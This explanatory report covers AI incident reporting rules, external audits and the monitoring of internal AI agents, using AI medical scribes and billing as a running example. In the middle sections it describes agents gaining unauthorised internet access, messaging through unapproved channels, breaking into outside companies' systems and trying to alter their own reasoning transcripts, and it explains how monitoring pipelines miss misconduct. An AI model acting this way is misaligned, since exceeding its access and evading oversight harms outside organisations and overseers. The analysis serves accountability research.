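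California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) was the first US law of its kind. Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) gives the law's starting date as January 1, 2026.

| | EU code of practice | EU high-risk rules | California's act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, if they sign | Providers of high-risk systems | Developers of frontier models, with extra duties for the largest |
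| Monitoring | Continuous, for "systemic" risks | Continuous, for the system's performance | No set method; large developers publish how they identify incidents |
| What they report | Deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, breaches of fundamental rights, serious cyber breaches, disruption of critical infrastructure | Much the same, without a separate cyber category | "Critical safety incidents", mainly physical injury or catastrophe |
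| To whom | The EU's AI Office, and national authorities where applicable | National market surveillance authority | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| Deadline | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cyber breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm | 2 days for infrastructure or widespread breaches of rights, 10 for deaths, 15 for the rest | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
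| In force | Yes | Largely postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | Yes |

#### Inflated bills under the EU code

Suppose hundreds of clinics in Germany used a scribe built on a frontier model, and their bills rose because the notes described examinations nobody had carried out. The developer's duty to monitor covers only systemic risks. The experts who led the drafting of the code say the core requirement for a systemic risk is that it be specific to the abilities of the most advanced models. A much older model can also pad a note, so inflated billing would probably fall outside the definition.

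The code does require developers that sign it to list possible systemic risks using evidence from monitoring, incidents and near misses, and to include an open-ended search for unexpected behaviour in their tests. This is more than any of the twelve companies that SaferAI scored had promised in its own framework. These steps could lead a developer to discover the German clinics' notes, but the developer might then conclude that the problem wasn't systemic.

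The duty to report incidents is broader because it covers several kinds of serious harm. Of these, harm to property is the closest to inflated bills. But it's unclear whether "property" includes money that an insurer overpays, and a small overcharge on one bill is hardly serious. The code lets a company combine several similar serious incidents in one report, but has no rule for adding up minor ones.

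A false note could still lead to a reportable incident. If another doctor relied on an invented test result and gave a treatment that badly injured the patient, the developer would have 15 days to report the incident. The 15 days would begin only when the developer learned that its model was involved, and a developer that never sees the patient's chart might never learn this.

The code requires the company's report to describe the chain of events, the model's outputs, the inputs that led to them and any related pattern the company found through monitoring. The company must update the report at least every four weeks and send a final version within 60 days of resolving the incident. MLex (2025) reported that the Commission had published a template for these reports.

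The company must also keep its documentation of the incident for at least five years. The code's drafters recognised that evidence is often scattered, and that companies may have lost or overwritten it by the time they hear of an incident. But the five-year rule covers what the company gathered under its reporting duties, and doesn't oblige a developer to keep every clinic's prompts in case one later matters.

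#### Inflated bills under the high-risk rules

These rules suit the German clinics better in one respect, because they apply to the finished product. A clinic can warn the software firm, which can then warn a public authority, even if the model's developer knows nothing about the problem.

But the scribe first has to qualify as high-risk. One way is to perform a safety function in a regulated product. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, explains that software intended solely for purposes such as user assistance, service efficiency or automation doesn't perform one. That describes most scribes fairly well. A product that also suggested diagnoses might qualify as a medical device, but the authorities would still have to decide that an inflated bill counted as a serious incident.

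The sources also disagree about whether any of this applies yet. The EU delayed the high-risk rules partly because the technical standards weren't ready. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives start dates of December 2, 2027 for the listed sensitive uses and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* treats the monitoring and reporting duties for some regulated products as in force since August 2, 2026.

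The disagreement may arise because the delay covers the part of the Act that defines high-risk systems, while the monitoring duties are in another part. Even if the duties have formally begun, it's hard to see which products they could cover before the definition applies.

#### Inflated bills under California's act

California's definition of a critical safety incident is narrower. It covers death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model or its developer loses control of it, and harm from a catastrophic risk. It also covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes catastrophe much more likely. According to a California State Assembly analysis, late changes to the bill limited some of these categories to incidents that result in harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

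Inflated bills cause no physical injury in themselves, so they would have to count as a catastrophe. The law sets a $1 billion threshold for a single incident, which OpenAI adopted. It also limits the kinds of conduct that can qualify. Theft by false pretences, which could describe a padded insurance claim, can qualify only if the model acted without meaningful human oversight. A doctor signing the note would probably count as oversight, even if the doctor barely read it.

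The California Legislature's *SB 53* also lets members of the public report incidents. A nurse who noticed invented examinations could write to the Office of Emergency Services, but the office would probably find that the examinations didn't meet the law's definition of a reportable incident. Insurers also might not hear about the report. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025) notes that reports are exempt from the state's public records law, although officials may share them with other parts of government.

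Every three months, large developers must also send the state a summary of catastrophic risks from their internal use of AI, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*. These summaries cover the models a company runs for itself, not what happens in clinics.

Williams and Scurrell say public incident figures are severe underestimates, partly because legal thresholds are high. The figures they cite rose from 233 incidents in 2024 to 362 in 2025. A pattern of inflated bills could grow for years without adding a single incident to the total.

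### Auditing a whole company

The EU code already requires developers to let enough independent evaluators use the most capable version of a model for free. Developers must also give them the model's written reasoning, where available, and a version with the fewest safeguards. A developer may not retaliate against evaluators for publishing unfavorable findings, and can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. These evaluators could give the model a thousand recorded clinic visits and check the notes it writes, but they wouldn't learn how real clinics use it.

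The auditing that Brundage and colleagues propose would go much further. An auditor would verify a developer's claims about safety and security, and compare its conduct with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. To do this, the auditor would need confidential material, such as training details, records of management decisions and interviews with staff.

They want audits to cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social effects such as addiction to AI. Unintended behaviour includes errors that harm users, their property or other people, with no minimum death toll or financial loss. Notes that exaggerate what happened in medical visits would fit this description far more easily than they fit California's.

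Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits. The first matches the best current practice. It relies heavily on what the company provides and mostly supports conclusions about a particular system. At the second, auditors get more confidential information and examine the company as a whole. They recommend the first level for all frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the leading ones. An auditor at the fourth level could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet has the techniques needed for the third or fourth level.

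The second level could have helped at OpenAI in early 2025, when the company had classifiers for troubling conversations but no team to use them. An auditor who interviewed the safety staff could have discovered this by asking who received the scores, whereas a published test of the classifiers would have shown only that they worked.

To keep up with changes, auditors would combine occasional deep reviews with automated checks, and withdraw a conclusion once its assumptions no longer held. For example, an auditor might conclude that a developer's health monitoring was adequate as long as the company kept the data it had in March. If the company then changed its retention setting, the auditor would withdraw that conclusion.

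An auditor who depends on a company's fees may hesitate to criticise it. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial ties and to wait before moving between audit firms and developers. They also want a body to supervise the auditors, modelled on the one the United States created for accountants after the Enron scandal. Enron had an outside auditor, however, so the accountants' history is not as simple an argument for outside checks as advocates sometimes suggest.

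Illinois has adopted part of this idea in SB 315, which requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law. The law is mainly about catastrophic risk, so an auditor could find a developer fully compliant without checking any medical notes.

### Assessors inside the company

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, September 2026) proposed giving independent assessors much the same access as a developer's own safety staff. The assessors would normally work in the developer's offices, where they could examine live systems, read internal documents and ask the person responsible about anything odd.

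Two trials had already taken place. In one, in March 2026, a staff member of METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several vulnerabilities. Anthropic could not have disclosed these in its own reports, however honest, because nobody had known about them.

That summer, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents behind the Hugging Face break-in. Even on site, they couldn't question the model involved or get direct access to the relevant infrastructure data. There was so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

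Charnock and colleagues therefore want the terms settled in advance. Assessors would work continuously and publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The developer could remove sensitive passages but not those that were merely unwelcome, and the assessors would tell readers if a removal affected their conclusions. They would take serious unresolved problems to the developer's board or a similar body, and then to a government agency if the developer still did nothing.

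The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to hosting embedded assessors, and Anthropic's has committed to a continuing arrangement. The assessors' value will depend on terms that outsiders can check.

The proposal focuses on developers' own use of AI. Assessors would examine how a company monitors its internal agents, what it permits them to do and whether its models behave as intended. Charnock and colleagues chose this focus because the dangers are urgent and the trials had shown that the work was feasible. They hope assessors will later cover other areas. Under the current proposal, an assessor could spend a year at OpenAI without examining how it handles complaints from ChatGPT users or how its health customers use its models.

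### Research on what people actually ask

Stein and Dunlop want regulators to make companies give vetted researchers access. They point out that card companies continuously send anonymised payment data to Britain's Office for National Statistics, which publishes it for economic research. When they wrote in 2024, no government had comparable powers over data on AI use.

Software can let researchers send a question to the company's server and receive a result without reading the conversations behind it. Anthropic's experiment with three outside groups in the spring showed that outsiders ask different questions, but Anthropic could choose whether to open its data. A legal right of access would let researchers study subjects that the company would prefer to leave alone.

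A researcher could measure how often draft medical notes mention an examination that is missing from the transcript, and whether the rate differs between software firms. A developer's report on popular uses of its model would show only that many people use it for documentation.

Stein and Dunlop also see a danger in giving governments such access, because officials who can scan citizens' chats with AI can threaten political freedom, especially in a country that is becoming more authoritarian. One option they mention is monitoring only businesses that use autonomous agents or work in high-risk industries. They suggest that business use in general needs less privacy protection because it affects people less directly. That distinction fails in a clinic, because the firm that supplies the clinic's software is a business customer whose prompts contain some of the most private conversations people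 have.

### Testing models on public conversations

Outsiders can also avoid the privacy problem by applying a method from OpenAI to conversations that people have agreed to publish. In *Deployment Simulation*, OpenAI staff take recent conversations, delete the old model's last answer and have a new model write another. They then count the bad answers to estimate how often the new model will misbehave after release.

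In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested whether people without OpenAI's private data could do the same. They used WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 that users had agreed to share. Five OpenAI models each wrote new answers to about 100,000 of these conversations. One of the five, GPT-5 Thinking, also checked all the answers for 19 kinds of problem. The team then compared the results with OpenAI's estimates from real traffic.

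A sample of this size can catch quite rare failures. If a model makes a certain mistake in 0.003% of its answers, the mistake should appear about three times in 100,000, and the chance of seeing it at least once is

1 − 0.99997¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95.

For three of the newer models, the predictions were wrong by a factor of about three on average. Across all the models, 95% of predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. So if the public test predicted one failure in 1,000 answers, the real rate could be one in 100 or one in 10,000. The predictions are too rough for setting insurance premiums but good enough to distinguish a common fault from a very rare one. The test also detected that GPT-5.1 was using web search as a calculator.

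The method can compare rival companies, which a company's report on its own traffic can't do. Sheahan and Carroll tested 15 models from four developers and got a ranking similar to that of an established alignment test. They acknowledge that the judge, an OpenAI model, may have favoured other OpenAI models. A second judge produced almost the same ranking, but it was also an OpenAI model.

Old chats are a poor guide to newer kinds of work. Six of the 19 problems mostly concern agents, and the errors for those six were about 37 times as large as for the others. One of the six, "fabricated facts", is the closest problem on the list to an examination that never happened, and none of the 19 concerns billing.

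A better test for scribes would need recordings of medical visits from patients who had agreed to take part. Researchers could give the same recordings to several models, with the instructions that software firms use, and count the unsupported statements in each draft. They could do this without a developer's permission if its model was publicly available. They would learn which models tend to exaggerate, but they would need somebody's private data to know whether the models did so in clinics, as Sheahan and Carroll needed OpenAI's.

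### What developers can say against outside checks

Confidentiality is the most obvious objection. An assessor in a developer's office may see trade secrets by accident, and could later work for a competitor. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising assessors, keeping them away from unrelated work, limiting what they take home and making them wait before they join a rival. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already give financial auditors and potential buyers sensitive information under similar conditions.

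These precautions protect the developer's secrets better than a patient's. A hospital that has refused to let OpenAI's staff read its notes is unlikely to let an auditor it didn't choose read them. Auditors could check the monitoring software and its totals without reading the notes, but then they would have to trust the automated labels.

Security is a stronger objection to remote access than to on-site access. Every outside account that can reach a model's internals gives thieves another way in. Charnock and colleagues argue that a developer can protect its systems better if the assessor uses a supervised computer in the developer's building.

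Developers may also worry that an assessor's report that they ignored a problem could damage their reputation and end up in court. For a medical customer, a written finding about exaggerated notes might become evidence under the False Claims Act, the US law against false bills to the government. Charnock and colleagues recommend agreeing in advance how to publish findings and what to do if a court demands them. This makes the risk more predictable, but outside scrutiny won't be credible if it never produces embarrassing evidence.

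Assessments also take time from people who would otherwise be improving safety. Standard contracts and a dedicated contact person would save some of that time. Auditing every use of a general-purpose model would still be too expensive, so somebody would have to choose what to audit. If the developer chose, auditors could easily end up examining the catastrophic risks it already monitors.

The shortage of expertise may be the hardest problem to solve quickly. When the Commission published the EU code, the experts who led its drafting wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. They warned that the office had capable employees but too few, and nobody assigned to follow developments at the frontier. Brundage and colleagues likewise want many more audit firms, without a fall in quality.

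Few people who can find flaws in an agent's monitoring system can also judge whether a knee examination justifies a higher payment. Brundage and colleagues suggest that audit firms team up with other specialists, who in this case would have to include professional medical claims reviewers.

### Who would see both the note and the claim?

Most of these proposals would leave the gap between hospitals and insurers unchanged. Embedded assessors would study the developer's internal agents. Tests on public conversations would examine only the draft. California's officials would receive reports about catastrophes, and the EU's AI Office would mostly learn what developers already knew.

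Company-wide audits and research access could let outsiders see the prompts and drafts that the developer holds, but no more than its employees can see. If a clinic's software uses the model through a cloud provider or under zero data retention, the auditor will find no old notes. The developer won't have the insurer's claims in any case.

The EU's high-risk rules come closest to closing the gap, because they give the clinic, the software firm and a public authority a way to pass on warnings. But they probably don't cover an ordinary AI scribe, and they rely on a clinic to report a problem that may be earning it money.

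The better data that Stein and Dunlop demand on who uses which model could help regulators look for harm. Suppose that software firms told a health regulator which clinics had started using an AI scribe, on what date and with which model. The regulator could compare those clinics' claims before and after the date with claims from clinics that hadn't adopted one. This comparison wouldn't require any patient's conversation. If bills rose soon after clinics adopted the scribe, investigators could ask a small number of them for the recordings and notes, provided somebody had kept them.

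## Do developers notice harm in their own records in time?

AI companies use agents in their own work to write code, run experiments and test new models. A developer reviewing the records of this work faces none of the obstacles it would face with a clinic's notes, because the developer is also the customer. No contract stops it from reading the text, and it can keep every record for as long as it likes. Lack of access therefore can't explain a failure to notice serious misconduct in these records.

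In 2025 outsiders could hardly tell whether companies looked at all. A former OpenAI researcher argued in *AI companies’ unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks* that people should assume a company can't see everything its models do internally unless it explicitly says it can. At a minimum, the researcher wanted companies to log all internal use of frontier models, analyse the logs and follow up on anything worrying. The researcher thought a mistake inside an AI company could harm people outside it, as a mistake in a pathogen laboratory can, whereas a carmaker can test a faulty prototype on its own grounds without endangering anyone outside.

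### How a company reviews its agents' work

The usual method is offline monitoring, which means reviewing an agent's actions after it has taken them. The company keeps a transcript of each task, including the agent's commands and, where available, its written reasoning. A separate model, called a monitor, reads the transcripts and flags suspicious activity. Human reviewers then judge whether the flagged cases are concerning and decide how to respond.

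A flag may go through several automated steps before a person sees it. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four layers that come before human responders: probes that read the network's internal activity, a model that reviews the work, an agent that investigates, and a further automated investigation. The later layers use more computing power, so the company can't run them on everything.

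Companies have to filter what their monitors flag before people review it. Suppose a company's agents produce a million transcripts a month and the monitor wrongly flags 1% of them. A small team can't review 10,000 false alarms, so the company adds a filter, which will probably discard some real misconduct too.

### What the published figures leave out

*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a 2026 study by the AI policy think tank GovAI, found that only OpenAI and Anthropic had published anything about their offline monitoring. Both companies test whether their monitors flag synthetic attacks, which are invented transcripts of the kind of harm a misbehaving agent might do.

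A monitor that flags most synthetic attacks may still belong to a process that misses most real ones. If misconduct is equally common everywhere in the company, then

share caught = share of work monitored × share flagged × share kept by later filters × share that reviewers recognise.

With invented figures of 60%, 90%, 80% and 75%, the company would catch about 32% of attacks (0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.75 ≈ 0.32), even with a monitor that catches 90%.

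Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, which is the second factor in this formula, but not how many of those flags get through the later filters to a person. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged. That would be impressive if the employees noticed subtle cases, but they may have noticed only the obvious ones. GovAI concludes that an outsider can't judge from these figures how well either company's process works as a whole.

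GovAI recommends that companies publish four measures:

1. The share of model outputs they monitor, for each type of deployment.
2. The share of synthetic attacks that reach human review.
3. The share of those that the reviewers escalate.
4. The time between an attack and its detection.

It also recommends that synthetic attacks resemble those a real model might attempt, because otherwise the second and third measures mean little. OpenAI now tests its monitors on recorded incidents as well as simulated attacks. Recorded incidents are realistic, but they include only misconduct that somebody has already found.

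In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admitted that reviewers had sometimes dismissed an automated system's correct warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms. As a result, the tasks stayed in use longer than they should have.

### Who noticed the incidents of 2026

The table gives three sets of incidents as examples. It draws on OpenAI's technical report about the break-in at Hugging Face, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and a September story for Axios by Mills (2026), in *Scoop*.

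| | Hugging Face break-in | Anthropic's three incidents | Episodes under review in September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test or live use | OpenAI's internal test, which reached a real company | Tests in a partner's environment, which reached three real organisations | Both |
| Who noticed first | Hugging Face | Anthropic, searching old records after OpenAI's disclosure | The companies and outside researchers, in proportions nobody has published |
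| Delay | 9 days from the start of the break-in until OpenAI suspected its own agents | About 12 to 16 weeks for the earliest | Unknown |
| Known harm | Agents took private code and some internal data | Agents took passwords or similar credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of one company's real data | None known in most cases |

#### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's staff had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face. In late May an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages through an unapproved channel and other agents using the internet without permission. On June 27 a security tool raised an alert. The responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test, and the staff on call advised them that they didn't need to stop it.

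Another alert followed on July 5, after the agents overloaded an internal service. This time responders found that agents had taken control of the service, and they shut it down. But the leaders responsible for handling incidents didn't understand the significance of the agents' messages to one another, and cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7. Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and 13.

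Hugging Face detected the intrusion and ended it without OpenAI's help, KQED reported, and disclosed it on July 16. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a concerned customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. A separate alert on July 19 led OpenAI to investigate its agents, and on July 20 it found evidence connecting them to the attack. It told the public on July 21.

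OpenAI had early signals, and its staff investigated two of them but underestimated what they had found. The company has acknowledged that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Its monitoring of agents' reasoning had also concentrated on internal coding rather than research work such as this test, a weakness that GovAI's first measure would have exposed. The simple formula above is too generous in such a case, because it assumes that misconduct is no more common in the work a company leaves unmonitored than in the work it monitors.

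Working out the scale of the attack took even longer. More than a month afterward, METR found that about 700 agents had taken part, while earlier accounts had suggested one or two, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The investigators had expected to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six. Charnock and colleagues estimated that their AI-assisted analysis of about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million messages cost roughly $400,000. Reconstructing who did what, and why, costs far more than sorting conversations by topic, as Clio does.

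Even complete records may be misleading. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Sam Manning, a researcher at GovAI, told reporters the agents had tried to alter the transcripts of their own reasoning.

#### Anthropic searches its old tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records. It began on July 23 and reviewed 141,006 test runs. By the next day, it had found three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. A misunderstanding with an outside testing partner had left the models with internet access that neither company knew about.

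The earliest incident dated from April. Once Anthropic knew what to look for, it took about a day to find something it had overlooked for months. It told the affected organisations on July 27. The two it could reach hadn't noticed anything, so waiting for a victim to complain wouldn't have worked. In one incident, a public software registry's automatic security system removed a harmful package about an hour after Claude published it, but Anthropic learned of the incident only through its own review.

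Anthropic later explained that its monitoring had missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties. It had watched some high-risk tests in real time, but for most it ran an automated review on a sample of transcripts afterwards. It gave no figure for the size of the sample. If it had reviewed a random 10% of the runs, the chance of including at least one of the six would have been

1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.47.

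Four of the six runs belonged to one incident, and the other two incidents had one run each. The chance of seeing something from all three would have been

(1 − 0.9⁴) × 0.1 × 0.1 ≈ 0.003.

Even a lucky sample would have helped only if the reviewer had realised that the systems under attack were real.

#### Tens of thousands of episodes

By late September, OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes in which models had taken steps that an outside evaluator would consider problematic. Mills relied on unnamed sources for this total, which includes failed attempts as well as successful ones. Some episodes came from tests in which the companies deliberately tried to make a model misbehave. Most weren't known to have caused real-world harm, though investigators hadn't finished looking.

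A large total is less surprising given how much the companies test. In several hundred thousand runs, a problem that occurs a few percent of the time would produce more than ten thousand episodes. Readers therefore can't judge from the total how dangerous the models are or how many episodes the companies missed at the time.

Some episodes did affect outsiders. OpenAI's agents posted 53 images from ChatGPT users online and breached an Australian government website. On July 28, in an update to its first account of the break-in, OpenAI (2026) had said that it had found nothing else as severe or as large as the Hugging Face attack. In September, its chief executive, Sam Altman, still called that attack the worst, so the new discoveries didn't contradict the company's July statement about severity. But two months after it began to look, OpenAI was still finding out what its agents had done, and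 Altman conceded that the review had "not been as fast as we would have liked".

### What OpenAI changed

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026), OpenAI acknowledged that its earlier monitoring had not covered every training run or other use in which models had access to tools. The new monitoring also covers evaluations with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models behind the Hugging Face attack.

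The shift in the burden of proof may matter more. In June the staff on call could let a suspicious test continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rules, a likely breach of a critical security boundary alerts the safety, security and research teams at any hour. If they can't confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

OpenAI has also made it easier to stop an agent. Its *Control Room*, published in November, describes a central system that tracks every research job in which a model produces output and can halt that output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. If OpenAI meets all its targets, including an alert within 30 minutes of the monitors' first sign of trouble, the output should stop about an hour after that sign. Twenty-three days passed between the June 27 alert and the discovery that OpenAI's agents had attacked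 Hugging Face.

According to OpenAI, the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI is judging its own system on an attack whose details it already knew, and the next incident may look different. An alert also doesn't guarantee that anyone will intervene. In June, people received one and let the agents carry on. OpenAI acknowledges in *How we measure alignment* (2026) that monitoring has limits, and combines it with fixed tests and audits that try to provoke bad behaviour.

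On September 16, OpenAI adopted a voluntary system for tracking, investigating and disclosing misconduct by its models. The company published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports on behaviour from the previous six months. Regular reports like these could let outsiders calculate GovAI's fourth measure if they included when each event happened and when somebody noticed it, though OpenAI would still choose which cases to publish.

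### California's suit

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in a state court in San Francisco (Barmann, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, 2026). Bonta alleges that the company knowingly developed advanced models without adequate monitoring and safeguards, and that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable". He also accuses OpenAI of making deceptive claims about safety (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026).

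OpenAI's timeline supports part of the complaint about oversight, because employees saw warning signs weeks before the attack. The timeline is weaker evidence that the company foresaw an attack on an outside business. The staff who let the test continue in June apparently didn't expect one, and OpenAI says it underestimated the model. But a court may decide that a company testing a model's ability to hack should have expected such an attack.

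Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. According to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and withheld details of "the full universe of incidents known to the company". OpenAI can contest these allegations. If they are correct, even a state with subpoena powers has struggled to learn what a developer knew and when. Nobody can judge whether a company acted in time without knowing when it learned of the harm.

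### What this means for customers' products

These incidents are a poor guide to how often developers miss cyberattacks by their customers, because OpenAI and Anthropic had both switched off some of their usual protections to measure what the models could do. Each company says the safeguards on its public products would have detected or blocked the behaviour. No one has independently tested either claim, but both are believable because those safeguards target this kind of activity. The September episodes are a reason for some caution, since several of them happened in real use.

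A developer can make the same organisational mistakes with a hospital's text as with text from its own laboratory. It can leave a whole category of work unmonitored, check too small a sample, or misjudge a warning. With the hospital's text, it would also have fewer records to search. Anthropic was able to find an April incident in July because it still had the transcripts. If it had deleted them after 30 days, as it does by default with customers' text from its most capable models, they would have been gone before it searched.

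A developer could still search customers' records quickly if it had the text and a precise question. Anthropic asked whether a model had reached the internet from a test that should have been sealed off, and software could look for signs of that in more than a hundred thousand runs.

The same distinction would apply to billing. Suppose a clinic gives an agent access to its billing system. If the agent broke into an insurer's computers to get claims approved, that would be the kind of unauthorised access OpenAI's monitors are designed to catch. If it billed for an examination that never took place, it would be using access the clinic had given it, and the record would show an agent filling in a form. OpenAI's monitors also look for deception, but detecting it here would require information about whether the examination took place.

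## Could a developer recognise fraudulent medical billing?

A developer could sometimes tell that a note describes more than the doctor and patient discussed. It could rarely tell that the resulting bill was fraudulent, because fraud depends on what happened during the visit, which codes the clinic chose and what the clinic intended. Even specialists who read the same note often disagree about the correct code.

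### How a visit becomes a bill

*Science & Tech Spotlight* (2026), a briefing by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, describes the usual billing process in the United States. After the doctor finishes the note, a medical coder reads it with the rest of the patient's record and assigns standard codes for the diagnosis and the services provided. The clinic sends the codes to the insurer on a claim, which the insurer pays, reduces or refuses. Software that suggests codes to human coders is already widespread, and newer tools may assign codes without a person.

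The service code for an ordinary clinic visit also indicates how demanding the visit was. Codes for returning patients run from 99211 to 99215, and higher codes pay more. The clinic can choose the code based on the total time the doctor spent or the difficulty of the doctor's decisions. *Taming the Real-world Complexities in CPT E/M Coding with Large Language Models* (Nassar, Lin and colleagues, 2025) explains that coders judge difficulty by rating the problems the doctor dealt with, the data the doctor reviewed and the risk to the patient. Each rating can be straightforward, low, moderate or high, and the visit qualifies for a level if at least two of the three ratings reach it.

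### One word that raises the bill

Suppose a woman whose doctor has treated her arthritic knee for years comes in for a check-up. The doctor orders no tests but renews a prescription, which counts as moderate risk. If the arthritis is stable, the problem counts as low, so only one rating is moderate and the clinic should bill 99213. If the arthritis has got worse, the problem also counts as moderate, and the clinic can bill 99214. A one-level difference can change the bill by about $50 on average, according to Advisory Board (2026), a healthcare research firm.

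An AI scribe drafts a note with the words "knee arthritis, worsening". The doctor signs it, and the clinic bills the visit under billing code 99214. This sequence has at least three possible explanations.

| Explanation | What happened | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Fuller documentation | The patient said she could no longer manage the stairs. Before the clinic had a scribe, the doctor would have left this out. | The recording includes her remark |
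| Honest error | Her husband, who had come along, said his own knee was getting worse. The software attributed the remark to her, and the doctor didn't notice. | The recording has the remark in his voice |
| Upcoding | Nobody mentioned a change. The clinic had told the software to describe chronic conditions as worsening whenever possible. | The recording has no such remark, and the prompt contains the instruction |

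The note is the same in every case, so an insurer can't tell from it which explanation is right. A developer that keeps prompts has more evidence, because the prompt includes the transcript and the instructions. But if the transcript doesn't identify the speakers, the developer could make the same mistake as the scribe. Whether a false bill amounts to fraud also depends on what the clinic knew.

The example also shows why a developer would need to understand the billing rules. Since 2021, the billing level of an ordinary visit has depended less on how thoroughly the doctor records the history and physical examination. A classifier that searched only for invented examinations could therefore miss the one word that changed the payment.

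People who know the coding rules can still disagree about how to apply them. While building an automated coding system at Oracle, Nassar and colleagues had an in-house expert review 117 real visits that a professional coder had already coded. The expert disagreed with the coder on 65 of them (56%). A developer that trained a classifier on either person's judgment would count many of the other's decisions as errors.

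### Did bills rise when hospitals adopted AI scribes?

Coding intensity is the average level at which providers bill for care. Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination* examined it at six large hospital systems that had announced their use of AI scribes. Trilliant, a company that analyses the healthcare market, used insurance claims from 2018 to 2024. The table gives the share of clinic visits that each system billed at the two highest levels.

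| System | Returning patients, 2018 | Returning patients, 2024 | New patients, 2018 | New patients, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 59.8% | 67.2% | 51.3% | 64.8% |
| B | 40.9% | 52.7% | 42.9% | 57.6% |
| C | 65.3% | 72.9% | 60.5% | 80.0% |
| D | 50.4% | 60.2% | 44.5% | 63.7% |
| E | 56.6% | 64.6% | 47.5% | 67.0% |
| F | 47.8% | 57.7% | 43.7% | 60.2% |

The rise is large and consistent, but the study has no comparison group of hospitals without scribes. Trilliant had earlier found that code 99214 alone grew from 38.5% to 45.0% of all visits to doctors' offices between 2018 and 2023. The two measures differ, but they suggest that much of the increase for returning patients might have happened without scribes. The study period also includes the 2021 change in the coding rules, and hospitals adopted most of their scribes near the end of the period.

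Trilliant also compared 2021 with 2024, after the new rules had taken effect. The share of high-level bills for returning patients rose for every group of diagnoses, but by only about two percentage points for ear and skin conditions and by more than nine for mental and behavioural disorders. This could be because scribes help more in long conversations, or because a growing number of patients have serious mental health problems.

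#### The $2.3 billion estimate

Hospital stays provide a second set of evidence. Insurers usually pay a hospital a set amount for each type of admission, and more if the record lists a complication. In *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (2026), Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues analysed claims for such admissions from April 2022 to March 2025. They did this for Blue Health Intelligence, the data partner of the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, a group of US insurers. At the 10% of hospitals where complex cases grew fastest, the share of admissions coded as complex rose from 46.8% to 59.8%, compared with a rise from 51.2% to 55.4% at the other hospitals.

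Selecting the fastest-growing hospitals guarantees a steep rise in that group, so the team also looked for a diagnosis whose treatment would appear in the claims. They chose anaemia caused by heavy bleeding after childbirth, which doctors often treat with a blood transfusion. At hospitals where this diagnosis grew by more than 30%, it rose from 4.0% to 12.3% of maternity admissions, while transfusions rose only from 0.8% to 1.2%. This is better evidence than a rise in codes alone, because it compares the diagnoses hospitals billed for with the treatment they gave. It still doesn't show that the diagnoses were false, since mild anaemia may not require a transfusion and the hospitals may previously have left it off their claims.

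One insurer then checked patients' charts at a hospital system where the diagnosis had risen from 2.9% to 23.5% of maternity admissions in two years. Fewer than 20% of the cases it audited met the clinical criteria. This is the study's strongest evidence of incorrect billing, though it comes from an insurer's audit of an extreme case. The audit doesn't show whether a scribe, a coding program or a person added the diagnosis.

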